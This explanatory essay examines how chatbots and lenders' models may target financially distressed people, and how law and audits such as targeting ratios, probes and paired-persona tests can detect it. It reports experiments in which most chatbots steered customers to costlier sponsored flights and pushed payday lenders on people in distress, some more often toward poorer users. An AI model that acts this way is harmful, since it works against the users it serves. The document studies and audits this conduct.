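Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models handle a conflict between a customer's interests and a sponsor's. The models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site and were told to favour sponsoring airlines. A sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and an equivalent unsponsored one cost $500 to $699. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

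The instruction did not mention the customers' wealth, but the models could infer it from details such as a job in a warehouse or as a neurosurgeon. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of the customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Most models recommended it less often to poorer customers. But the well-off customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, while the poorer ones had a problem with a landlord, a relative or a job, so the models may have been responding to urgency as much as to income.

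The results were less reassuring when the customer had already chosen a cheaper flight and asked the assistant to book it. When prompted to reason first, two models brought up the sponsored alternative more often with poorer customers than with well-off ones. Llama-4 Maverick did so in 53 per cent of conversations with poorer customers and 31 per cent with well-off customers, and Qwen-3 Next did so in 55 and 31 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro brought it up less often with poorer customers, in 66 per cent of conversations against 93 per cent with well-off customers. Nobody had told any of these models to treat rich and poor customers differently.

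In a separate test, ten of the models answered people with money problems. One person was a few hundred dollars short with the rent due in days, and another could not afford insulin for a younger brother. The models had instructions to promote two payday lenders when they believed it necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten suggested the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

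This test is close to the loan-offer example, and most of the models suggested expensive loans despite an instruction limited to the user's benefit. But everyone in the test was in distress, so it does not show that the models singled out such people. All the pressure to sell also came from a written instruction, and a model trained on commissions might behave worse, or differently.

How hard a chatbot sells depends heavily on its instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with books in which chatbots told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored titles than for others. They also tailored their pitch to the customer 65 points more often, but rarely made false claims. Chatbots that had sponsored books to show but were not told to persuade described all the books in much the same way.

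Real services may be more restrained than these experiments. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft say advertisements should be separate from a chatbot's answers and not influence them. If the companies keep to that, the immediate risk comes more from which advertisement appears beside a conversation about overdue rent than from what the chatbot recommends. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements in 2024.

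Users can also defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment with twelve models and found that the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect the recommendation before they think to ask for a table.

### Firms that looked for people in trouble

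Some firms targeted financially vulnerable people on purpose long before chatbots existed. The main record of this is *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee. The report followed a year-long investigation and found that data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, "sell products that identify financially vulnerable consumers" (quoted in Next TV's *Senate Data Broker Report*).

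The nine companies under review sorted households into groups with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It", "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and "Credit Crunched: City Families", according to Business Insider's *How Marketers Use Big Data To Prey On The Poor*. The name "Credit Crunched" shows that the list identified people in money trouble deliberately. Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, later asked six brokers for details of such products, according to the committee's *Rockefeller Presses Data Brokers for Details on Vulnerability-Based Marketing Tools*.

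There is strong evidence of what the brokers sold, but weaker evidence of what their customers did with it. Business Insider reported that marketers used the lists to sell risky financial products to the people least able to afford them. Inside Privacy's *Senate Panel Examines Data Broker Industry Releases Staff Report* quotes a more cautious passage, which warns of what may follow when data "end[s] up in the hands of predatory businesses". The staff report also acknowledged that brokers help companies offer people things they want. AdExchanger's *Sen Jay Rockefeller Puts Acxiom Epsilon and Experian on Notice* reports that Experian said at the committee's hearing that it vets the companies that buy its data. Debt charities as well as payday lenders could use a list of struggling households. The FTC's case against LeapLab shows that data about people in need reached a thief at least once,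 though LeapLab sold loan applications rather than lists of this kind.

The best-known example from a large platform involves emotional rather than financial distress. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document. Strümke and colleagues, relying on a later news article, write that the company used models to identify users as young as 14 who felt "insecure", "worthless" or "stressed", and that the document outlined how it could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

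If the account is accurate, Facebook staff had considered selling access to people at a weak moment, much like timing an offer for when someone's bank account is empty. The account does not show that any advertiser bought such access, or that the models were right about how the teenagers felt. Strümke and colleagues warn that models that infer mental states from online behaviour often perform poorly outside the data they were built on.

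Deliberate targeting is quite well documented because people who intend to find struggling customers tend to write it down. They name their lists, prepare sales documents and draw diagrams like the one in ACE Cash Express's training manual. Targeting that a model learns in training produces no such documents. The evidence for it is the simulation by Williams and colleagues, measurements showing that the traces a model would need exist, and the uneven treatment of rich and poor customers by chatbots that had no instructions on the subject. None of these studies examined a lender's model in use, so they are better evidence that such targeting can happen than of how often it does.

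A single system can also combine both routes. Suppose the firm behind the app buys data about its users from a broker to improve its predictions. One of the three hundred columns in the data gives each user's household group as a code number, and group 47 is households that are barely making ends meet. Training gives that number a large weight because people in group 47 accept more offers. The app's engineers may never have looked up what 47 stands for, even though the broker deliberately sorted those households by hardship.

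## Whether acting on a proxy counts as exploitation in law

An app that favours household group 47 is sending its offers to poor people, even if nobody at the firm has looked up what the code means. It is less clear whether this counts as exploitation under the AI Act. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability "due to" a specific economic situation, and does not mention systems that act on data merely correlated with such a situation.

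### A use or a correlation

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, could base its case on a system's effects. The ban does not require a firm to know who is vulnerable, and the European Commission's definition of exploitation depends on what a system does, not on intent. If the ban no longer applied once a firm deleted the income column from its data, a model that inferred income from the other columns could lawfully do the same thing to the same people.

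The firm would answer that relying on a signal correlated with a vulnerability is not the same as using the vulnerability. Its model responds to balance checks, and checking a balance is not a vulnerability. The model also treats the nurse on night shifts and the tenant with rent due alike, so it can hardly be exploiting something that only the tenant has. The firm might add that legislators dropped the words "known or predicted" from the ban, though that change fits either reading.

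One way to tell whether a model uses distress or is merely correlated with it is to ask where the firm's gain comes from. In the training example, the 1,050 users who checked their balance late at night accepted 105 offers. The 600 distressed users accepted 96 of these, and the other 450 accepted nine. If nobody in the group had been in distress, the firm could have expected only 21 acceptances, based on the other users' 2% acceptance rate. Most of its gain therefore depends on distress, which the model detects through the balance checks.

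A café chain whose model sends coupons to people who are awake at night may select many poor people, because night work is often badly paid, but it does not profit from their poverty. They buy coffee because they are tired, and the coupons would work equally well on well-paid night workers. A discount supermarket does profit from its customers' lack of money, but it also falls outside the Commission's definition of exploitation, because cheap food does them no harm.

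This approach also covers the nurse's case. The firm does not exploit the nurse by sending an offer, but it may still exploit the tenant.

### Postcodes and phone models

The European Commission's guidelines deal with proxies in paragraphs 110 and 111. Paragraph 110 contains the earlier example of an algorithm that uses postcodes to advertise predatory financial products to people in dire financial straits. The Commission treats this as exploiting their susceptibility to such advertisements "because of possible despair", but does not explain how the algorithm identifies their financial situation. It is therefore unclear whether the example covers distress inferred only from postcodes and similar data, or only firms that also hold direct evidence, such as debt records.

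The same paragraph then limits the ban. A system that disproportionately affects disadvantaged people because of biased training data "should not automatically be considered" exploitative, since it does not specifically target them. But the Commission does see targeting when a system is deliberately designed to target them, or when the unequal impact results from targeting proxies, such as postcodes, that closely correlate with protected characteristics.

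The loan-offer example does not fit the exception for inadvertent bias well. If a voice assistant misunderstands a regional accent because its training recordings contained too few speakers from that region, it harms those speakers by mistake, and its maker gains nothing from the errors. The app's model makes no such mistake, because late-night users do accept more offers and the model selects them for that reason. The firm's managers may not have intended this targeting, but the system earns its money through it.

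Paragraph 111 is more helpful to the firm. The Commission excludes systems that target consumers on wide-ranging variables such as the brand and model of their phone, the size of their city, and how much and where they travel. It accepts that these may reflect people's economic situation in general, but says they are not "determinative" of individuals in a specific economic situation. It also says that such variables "do not tangentially correlate" with vulnerable groups, which cannot be literally true if they reflect people's economic situation.

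The exclusion makes sense for a single trait, since a shop should be able to advertise phone cases by phone model, but a predictive model can combine many traits. Suppose one user in ten is in distress, and each of six such traits is twice as common among distressed users as among others. If the traits are unrelated within each group, one trait raises the chance of distress from 10 to 18 per cent, three raise it to 47 per cent and all six to 88 per cent. Real traits overlap, so a firm would need more than six, but commercial data sets often have hundreds.

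If the exclusion applies to each variable separately, a firm can accurately identify people in financial distress using only permitted variables. A court could instead apply the exclusion to the combined score. A score that identifies people in dire straits with 88 per cent probability closely correlates with their situation, whatever variables it uses. This reading fits Article 5 better, because the article prohibits certain AI systems rather than certain variables. It also fits the Commission's reason for the exclusion, which no longer holds when the variables together identify people in a specific situation.

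This reading makes the law less certain for firms. A firm can quickly compare a list of data columns with the guidelines, but to find out what the columns reveal in combination, it has to examine whom the model selects. The Commission also gives no figure for how strong a correlation must be to count as close. If 30 per cent of the people a score selects are in distress, that may be three times the rate expected by chance, but most of the people selected are still not in distress.

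The firm has a weaker argument when it relies on the app's own data than it would if it relied on users' phone models. Nine balance checks in one night are evidence about a user's finances, and a balance of €14 is close to direct evidence of financial vulnerability.

### Does it pay not to look?

In paragraph 110, the Commission also treats providers or deployers as exploiting people in a specific socio-economic situation if they are aware that their system unlawfully discriminates against those people, are aware of the likely significant harm, and have not taken appropriate corrective measures.

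The word "unlawfully" narrows the sentence considerably, because EU equality law does not generally prohibit treating people worse for being poor. Taken literally, the sentence would seldom apply to a system whose only fault was singling out people short of money.

The word "aware" creates a different problem. Suppose a test of the app's model costs €50,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing serious harm, which would cost €400,000 in lost profit to correct. The expected cost of testing and correcting any serious harm is €50,000 + 0.3 × €400,000 = €170,000. Suppose an authority has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the harm and would fine the firm €10 million if it was liable. A firm that never tested its harmful model would then risk a fine only if the law covered what the firm should have known.

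| Rule | Expected cost of testing and correcting | Expected cost of never testing |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for what the firm knew | €170,000 | €0 |
| Liable for what the firm should have known | €170,000 | 0.3 × 0.1 × €10 million = €300,000 |

Under the first rule, not testing is the cheapest option for the firm. The second rule makes testing worthwhile only if discovery is likely enough and the fine is large enough. With a fine of €5 million, the expected cost of never testing would fall to €150,000, and the firm would again do better not to test.

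The guidelines can be read to cover firms that are unaware of the harm they cause. The Commission writes that firms aware of the harm should "also" be considered to exploit people, which suggests that awareness is an additional route to liability rather than a condition in every case. On this reading, a firm that targets people through close proxies falls under the ban whether or not it knows of the harm, and awareness matters only where the harm is a side effect. Paragraph 110 also refers back to the Commission's general discussion of harm, where the standard is what a firm could reasonably have foreseen. A court could also disregard the awareness requirement, because the AI Act itself does not contain one.

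Courts elsewhere have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described a wilfully blind person as someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A lender that cancelled a test after an analyst warned about people who borrow at midnight might meet that description. The description would not fit a lender where the subject never came up, but a rule about what a firm ought to have known could still cover that lender.

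Even that rule can be hard to satisfy, as an English claim against the gambling company Betfair shows. Mr Gibson, a property owner, lost over £1.4 million. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, expert psychiatrists agreed that he had a gambling disorder, but the court found that Betfair did not know this and rejected the argument that it ought to have known. His appeal failed, and Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025) concludes that operators must intervene only if they have actual knowledge of problem gambling or constructive knowledge, meaning that they should have known about it.

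In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim by the widow of Luke Ashton, a gambler who had taken his own life. *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews, 2026) describes the judgment as guidance on when an operator must take care to prevent psychiatric injury. The lawyer Bethan Lloyd thinks it is important mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder, according to *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026). Her law firm has defended a gambling company against a problem gambler's claim, but the outcome of the Ashton case supports her view.

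Both claims depended on what a company should have seen in one person's account. An authority investigating the app would have an easier task, because it would look for a pattern among thousands of users, which the firm's own records can show.

### Discrimination law does without intent

Under the EU's equality directives, a firm can discriminate indirectly without knowing or intending it. An apparently neutral practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

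The Court of Justice has applied these rules to a proxy. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. The company said this prevented tampering. The Court held that the practice could be discriminatory even though it affected every household in the district, and that a non-Roma shopkeeper there could complain about it. In the loan-offer example, the same reasoning would stop the firm from arguing that its model treats the nurse and the tenant alike.

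But the EU directives protect characteristics such as ethnic origin and sex, not poverty. An authority would have to show that the app's offers fall disproportionately on, say, an ethnic minority. The Commission notes in paragraph 111 that systems exploiting socio-economic data might have this effect. Some national laws go further. Since 2016, French law has forbidden discrimination based on a particular vulnerability that results from a person's economic situation and is apparent or known to the discriminator. A French court might therefore have to decide whether hardship can be apparent to a firm when only its software has detected it.

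Unlike a ban on exploitation, discrimination law compares one group's treatment with another's, so a lender whose customers are all poor may exploit them without discriminating among them. A court would also have to accept that receiving more offers is a disadvantage, although most discrimination claims in lending concern people who were refused credit or paid more for it.

The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects borrowers from discrimination on grounds that include race, sex and income from public assistance. An American benefit claimant therefore has a protected characteristic that EU equality law does not recognise. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the regulation implementing the ECOA had contained an "effects test" since 1977, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because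 of its results.

The federal government has abandoned that test for credit. An executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A model that learns in training to favour people on public assistance is unlikely to leave such evidence.

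The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit effects-based tests. The National Consumer Law Center objects that this contradicts 50 years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, says in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* that courts "may well see through this". Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

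Disparate impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and some states' laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the change is likely to matter most for credit unrelated to housing, such as personal loans and other unsecured consumer lending. This category includes cash advances where they count as credit.

### What data reveal, and what a person agrees to

EU data protection law already treats some inferences like the facts they reveal. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of private interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data because they can reveal a person's sexual orientation, even though the declaration does not state it. In Meta Platforms (2023), the Court added that it does not matter whether the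 revealed information is correct or whether the firm was trying to obtain it.

If the same approach applied to the AI Act, a firm could hardly defend itself by saying that it never labelled users as financially distressed. But the GDPR's list of sensitive data includes health and not finances, so an app that infers depression from a user's sleepless nights may be processing sensitive data, while one that infers a shortage of money from the same nights is not. The two kinds of data can be hard to separate, since payments to betting sites may reveal both an addiction and a shortage of money.

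Ordinary personal data have some protection too. A firm needs a legal basis to process them, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must process them fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, counts manipulative designs and "nudging" as breaches of fairness. People can also make a firm stop profiling them for direct marketing by objecting at any time, but that right would help the tenant only if the tenant suspected the profiling.

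An English case tested whether vulnerability can invalidate a person's consent. From 2017 to 2019, the gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming profiled a customer known in court as RTM, mainly from his betting transactions, and sent him targeted marketing. RTM, a problem gambler, sued, claiming that the marketing had led him to gamble and lose more. In 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour because his condition had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not given his consent freely enough.

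The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. A court must decide whether that act was free, specific, informed and unambiguous, judging by what passed between the parties and the general nature of their relationship. It need not explore the customer's state of mind. He reasoned that otherwise no firm could be sure of complying, since it cannot know which customers have an addiction or are being blackmailed into ticking the box.

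Warby also rejected a compromise proposed by the company and supported by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Under this compromise, a customer's vulnerability could count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. He thought a company's knowledge could not determine whether its customer had consented. The compromise would also require courts to investigate two states of mind and might require companies to prove that they did not know something.

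On this reasoning, a tenant who agrees at 3 a.m., with the rent due, to receive personalised offers has validly consented, provided the app asked clearly and left a real choice. But consent does not make all later processing fair. Warby, outlining an argument that nobody had made, suggested that processing might be unfair if the firm "knew or should have known" that an "external factor" had overborne the person's will. An eviction threat might be such a factor.

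The company's lawyer had also accepted that a gambling firm cannot rely on its legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it has "grounds to know" of the problem. The trial judge had not found that the company had such grounds.

RTM's remaining claims, including unfairness, must go back to the High Court. That court may not settle the point about knowledge, because RTM's complaints of unfairness concerned the company's privacy notices. As of June 2026, nobody had applied to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Clifford Chance (2026).

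### The duty to notice

Financial regulators often want firms to infer distress. In its guidance on vulnerable customers, the FCA expects front-line staff to recognise signs of vulnerability and respond to them. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. FCA rules on overdrafts go further and require banks to monitor accounts for patterns of repeat use that suggest financial difficulty. In the EU, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive similarly requires lenders to have processes for detecting borrowers' financial difficulties early and to refer those who need it to debt advice.

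Under paragraph 133 of the European Commission's guidelines, a banking system that uses a client's age or specific socio-economic situation as an input does not exploit a vulnerability if it complies with the relevant EU laws, is designed to protect and support vulnerable people, and benefits them. A "financial health" service that detects overdrawn customers and sells them expensive loans would fail the last condition, even if its designers meant to help.

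A ban on inferring distress would make these duties impossible to perform. Suppose a bank's model detects that the tenant has checked an almost empty account nine times since yesterday. The bank could use that information to offer a loan, but it could also waive an overdraft charge, suggest a payment plan or pass on a debt charity's number. All these uses depend on the same inference, so banning it would rule out the helpful ones too.

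A rule could restrict the use of the inference instead. For example, a lender might be allowed to use signs of distress to lower a customer's costs, offer support or assess whether they can repay, but not to decide when to advertise credit to them. The rule would need an exception for refinancing, because a customer in debt may need a cheaper loan to replace several expensive ones. To prevent abuse, the exception could apply only if the new loan lowered the total the customer had to repay.

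A restriction on use also has to cover models that have no distress score. Even if the firm banned its marketing team from seeing such a score, a model optimised for profit per notification could learn the same pattern from balance checks. The protective score can help prevent this. In the training example, a firm that sent no loan offers to people who check their balance late at night would spare 600 of the 1,000 distressed users. The 450 others in that group would not get the offers either, but they could still open the app and borrow. The model might then find the remaining 400 distressed users through other data, so the firm would have to keep checking whom it selects.

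Few firms would voluntarily give up their most responsive customers this way. But regulators can make it harder for a firm to claim ignorance. A lender required to look for borrowers in difficulty cannot easily say it had no reason to know about them, and one that has already flagged the tenant for support has little excuse for sending a loan offer the same night. Such duties apply mainly to lenders and other financial firms. The operator of a chatbot that earns $8 for each borrower it sends to the app may have no duty to find out who those borrowers are.

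## Testing a system for exploitation

A firm that wants to know whom its system selects, or an auditor who wants to check, needs tests that work even when no data column mentions distress. Strümke and colleagues organise such tests around four questions about a suspect model:

1. Do its training data contain enough information about a given vulnerability?
2. Does it systematically treat vulnerable people differently?
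3. Has it built an internal representation of the vulnerability?
4. Does it assign high importance to features associated with the vulnerability?

A tester first has to choose which vulnerability to test for, because vulnerability has no single marker. Strümke and colleagues propose that legislators list the conditions to test for and that national agencies keep the list up to date. The definition of financial distress also affects the result. An auditor who counts only people in arrears would leave out a warehouse worker with €14 left until payday, and might clear a system that profits mainly from such workers.

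### Information in the data

Without inspecting the model itself, an auditor can check whether its data could reveal a condition by comparing the data columns with known signs of that condition. Strümke and colleagues mention irregular sleep and reduced physical activity as signs of depression. Signs of financial distress would include returned payments and a balance that reaches zero before each payday. A more thorough auditor could train a separate detector on the same columns, using people whose finances are known. If the detector identifies the distressed users, the suspect model could have identified them too.

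This check can clear only systems that have little data about their users. Even then, if a detector doesn't find the information, a better one still might. Almost any app that reads bank transactions will fail the check, including a harmless budgeting tool, so failing does not show that a system targets anyone.

### The targeting ratio

An auditor can test whether a system treats distressed people differently by comparing how often it selects them and other people for an offer. The targeting ratio is the share of distressed people selected divided by the share of other people selected. Suppose a newer version of the model in the loan-offer example selects 600 of the 1,000 distressed users and 900 of the other 9,000. The shares are 60 and 10 per cent, so the ratio is 6.

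To do this calculation, the auditor must know who is in distress. If nobody has recorded this, Strümke and colleagues suggest training a model, "model C", to detect the vulnerability, then comparing the people it flags with those the suspect model selects. The two models can use different data.

Model C's mistakes can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of the distressed users and 10 per cent of the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom the app selects. It then flags 700 distressed users and 900 others. The app selects 420 of those distressed users and 90 of the others, or 32 per cent of everyone flagged. It selects 12 per cent of the people model C does not flag, so the auditor measures a ratio of 2.7 instead of 6. But if both models rely on late-night balance checks, both will pick out the nurse on night shifts for the same habit, and the measured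 ratio will be too high.

Strümke and colleagues explain why standard fairness metrics are poorly suited to detecting exploitation. Most assume that one outcome is desirable, such as a job interview, and measure whether two groups get it in proportion. They also assume a clear definition of the group. The methods for correcting a model work best on small differences, and would not be effective if vulnerable people made up much of the target group. Equal proportions would also be the wrong goal in lending, because the firm could lower its ratio from 6 to 1 by sending offers to 5,400 of the 9,000 comfortable users, without sending any fewer to distressed users.

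### What demand for credit accounts for

The firm has an obvious reply to a ratio of 6. People in financial distress look for credit more often than others, and a lender naturally advertises loans to people who want them. The auditor can test this by separating users who had looked for credit before the offer from those who had not:

| Users | Distressed users selected | Others selected | Targeting ratio |
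|---|---|---|---|
| Had looked for credit | 560 of 800 (70%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 1.4 |
| Had not | 40 of 200 (20%) | 300 of 7,800 (3.8%) | 5.2 |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 6 |

The firm is partly right. Eighty per cent of the distressed users had searched for credit, compared with 13 per cent of the others. If the model had selected distressed users at the same rates as other users with the same search history, it would have selected 400 of the 800 who had searched for credit and about 8 of the 200 who had not, or 41 per cent of all distressed users. Demand for credit therefore accounts for about 31 percentage points of the 50-point gap between the two groups.

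That leaves 19 points, or about 192 distressed users whom the model selected for some other reason. The ratio of 5.2 looks much more alarming than the ratio of 1.4, but 160 of these 192 people had looked for credit, so an auditor who reported only the ratios would miss where most of the extra offers went.

The remaining gap does not prove exploitation, because the table treats someone who searched for a loan ten times last week the same as someone who searched once, though the first person probably wants a loan more. Adjusting for searches would also hide part of the app's own effect if last month's offers and repayments left users short of money and sent them looking for credit. The auditor should therefore report the ratio with and without the adjustment.

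The ratio also depends on what the auditor counts as an offer. If an app sends everyone the same number of notifications but at different hours, the auditor would have to calculate a separate ratio for midnight notifications.

### Probes of the model's internal state

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small, separate classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether a user is in distress. Strümke and colleagues propose feeding the network data from people with and without the vulnerability and checking whether its activations separate the two groups. This works only for neural networks, because a model with a single weight for late-night balance checks has no internal layers to probe.

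Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report that several open chatbots represent a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status as directions in their activations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations and found that three models inferred users' traits from stereotyped hobbies, food and drinks when the users had not described themselves. The effect was clearest for gender and race.

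A high probe score may reflect the test conversations more than the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined a study by Chen's group in which probes identified users' traits from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A simple classifier that counted short sequences in the text, without access to the chatbot, reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the trait, so the probes could not establish whether the chatbot represented it internally.

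Garg recommends comparing each probe with a floor, which is the accuracy that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy that the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe of the app's model detects distress with 82 per cent accuracy. If the best possible accuracy is 80 per cent using late-night balance checks alone and 90 per cent using all the data, the probe has recovered only 2 of the 10 percentage points that the model could have gained from the other data.

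Probes do much worse on real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested them on more than 34,000 conversations whose users had described themselves. The probes usually beat guessing in the later layers, but not by much. A larger model asked to guess users' traits outright did better in only two of seven categories than it would have by always naming the most common group. Neither data set recorded income, so a model might still detect money trouble more easily than education or religion.

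### Does the model use what it represents?

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that a successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a model, but gives no evidence for or against the model's using it. Strümke and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that one can assume a vulnerability was useful to the network if it shows up in a late layer or throughout the network. The app's model might carry the account balance through its layers because the same network also writes the notification text. A probe would find the balance even if it had no effect on who gets an offer.

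Researchers can test use by removing the information and seeing what changes. A simple method, mean projection, starts from the average activations of distressed users and of everyone else. Call the difference between these averages *w*. For a user with activations *h*, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

which deletes whatever part of *h* lies along *w*. The adjusted activations then have the same average in both groups.

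*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) sets out the checks that make it convincing to test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the model's internal representations. A probe must find the information before the removal but not after it. The model's performance must fall more than it does when the researcher deletes the same number of random directions, and performance should recover when the researcher puts the information back.

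Their results show why the comparison with random deletion matters. They removed information about grammatical relations from BERT, an older language model that had predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly:

| Removal method | Directions deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative method (INLP) | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |

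Accuracy collapsed with the iterative method, but it fell even further with random deletion, so the collapse doesn't show that BERT relies on grammar. The smaller fall under mean projection is much better evidence that it does.

If the app's model were a neural network, an auditor could run the same test on it, measuring the targeting ratio instead of word prediction. If the ratio fell from 6 to 2 after the removal but stayed near 6 after random deletion, the model's choices would depend on information along the deleted direction, though not necessarily information about distress. Distressed users search for credit far more often than others, so the difference between the two averages also contains information about credit searches, and deleting it removes some information about both distress and searches. To distinguish the two, the auditor would have to calculate *w* separately among users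 with the same search history.

A researcher can also alter the representation. One way is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could run the app's model on a financially comfortable user, insert activations from a run on a distressed user, and see whether the offer moves to midnight. Steering is similar, but pushes the activations in a chosen direction.

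Studies of chatbots have found that their representations of users affect their behaviour. Chen and colleagues conclude that the user representation influenced behaviour in every model they tested. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing a model's belief about a user's intent changed whether it refused the same request. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that representations of class, race and gender shape the careers and activities that models recommend.

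Steering shows that a representation can change the model's output, but not how often it does, because the artificial push may be stronger than anything that occurs in normal use. Removing the representation shows whether the model normally depends on the information in it, provided nothing else is removed too. Each weakness matters less if an auditor can run both tests.

### Which inputs carry the score

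Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a popular tool based on a rule from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the app's model predicts a 3 per cent chance of acceptance for a user it has no information about. Late-night balance checks alone raise the prediction to 10 per cent, being close to payday alone raises it to 5 per cent, and both together raise it to 16 per cent.

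The balance checks add 7 points if they come first and 11 if they come second, so their share is the average, 9 points. Being close to payday adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 13 points. Another tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the predictions around one case to show which inputs matter there.

An expert then has to judge whether the important inputs are informative about the vulnerability. For the app, this would be someone who knows how people in debt behave. Attribution doesn't help the expert distinguish the tenant with rent due from the nurse on night shifts, because the balance checks raise both scores by the same amount.

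Attributing a prediction to individual data columns can hide a proxy that is spread over many of them. If twenty overlapping signs of financial distress each add half a point to a score, none looks important, although together they add 10 points. The auditor can reduce this problem by measuring the contribution of related columns as a group. Someone must first recognise that the columns belong together, which is hard if one of them is an unexplained code for a household group.

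### Paired personas

Outsiders can test a chatbot without seeing its data or activations. In a paired-persona test, they send the same request many times, vary only the signs of money trouble, and compare the answers. In their flight-booking experiment, Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and social status. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the result, and found no significant change in the results when they reworded the instructions.

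A cleaner test than the flight experiment would vary money and urgency separately. For example, a user's boiler could have failed tonight or be due for replacement next spring, and the user could have either €20,000 in savings or €14 until payday. The tester would count how often the chatbot recommends a sponsored repair service that costs twice as much as an equivalent one. If it did so more often for the poorer user in both situations, urgency could not explain the difference.

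Stating a user's funds also lets the tester check whether the system recommends products the user can't afford. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, when customers had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average. When customers could afford neither flight, the models recommended the expensive one 32 per cent of the time.

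Chatbots vary their answers even when nothing about the user changes. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) therefore compares the difference between personas with the difference between repeated runs of the same persona. Repeated runs scored only 0.50 to 0.61 on its measure of agreement. A tester who asked each persona's question once could easily mistake this variation for discrimination.

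Small technical choices can matter even more. *Just Ask for a Table* first repeated the flight experiment from its published description and found sponsored recommendations in 4.7 per cent of answers, compared with the roughly 65 per cent implied by the original results. The language model judging the answers had reached its length limit before giving a verdict, so the software recorded every answer as "unclear". After correcting this and two other faults, the paper confirmed the main findings. Two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a person in money trouble in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

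Such results can also go out of date. The same researchers found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 71 per cent in the original study. They suspect that the company had changed the model but kept its name. Testing a single exchange may also miss behaviour that develops gradually. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked companion users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, a change that a test with fixed prompts would not detect.

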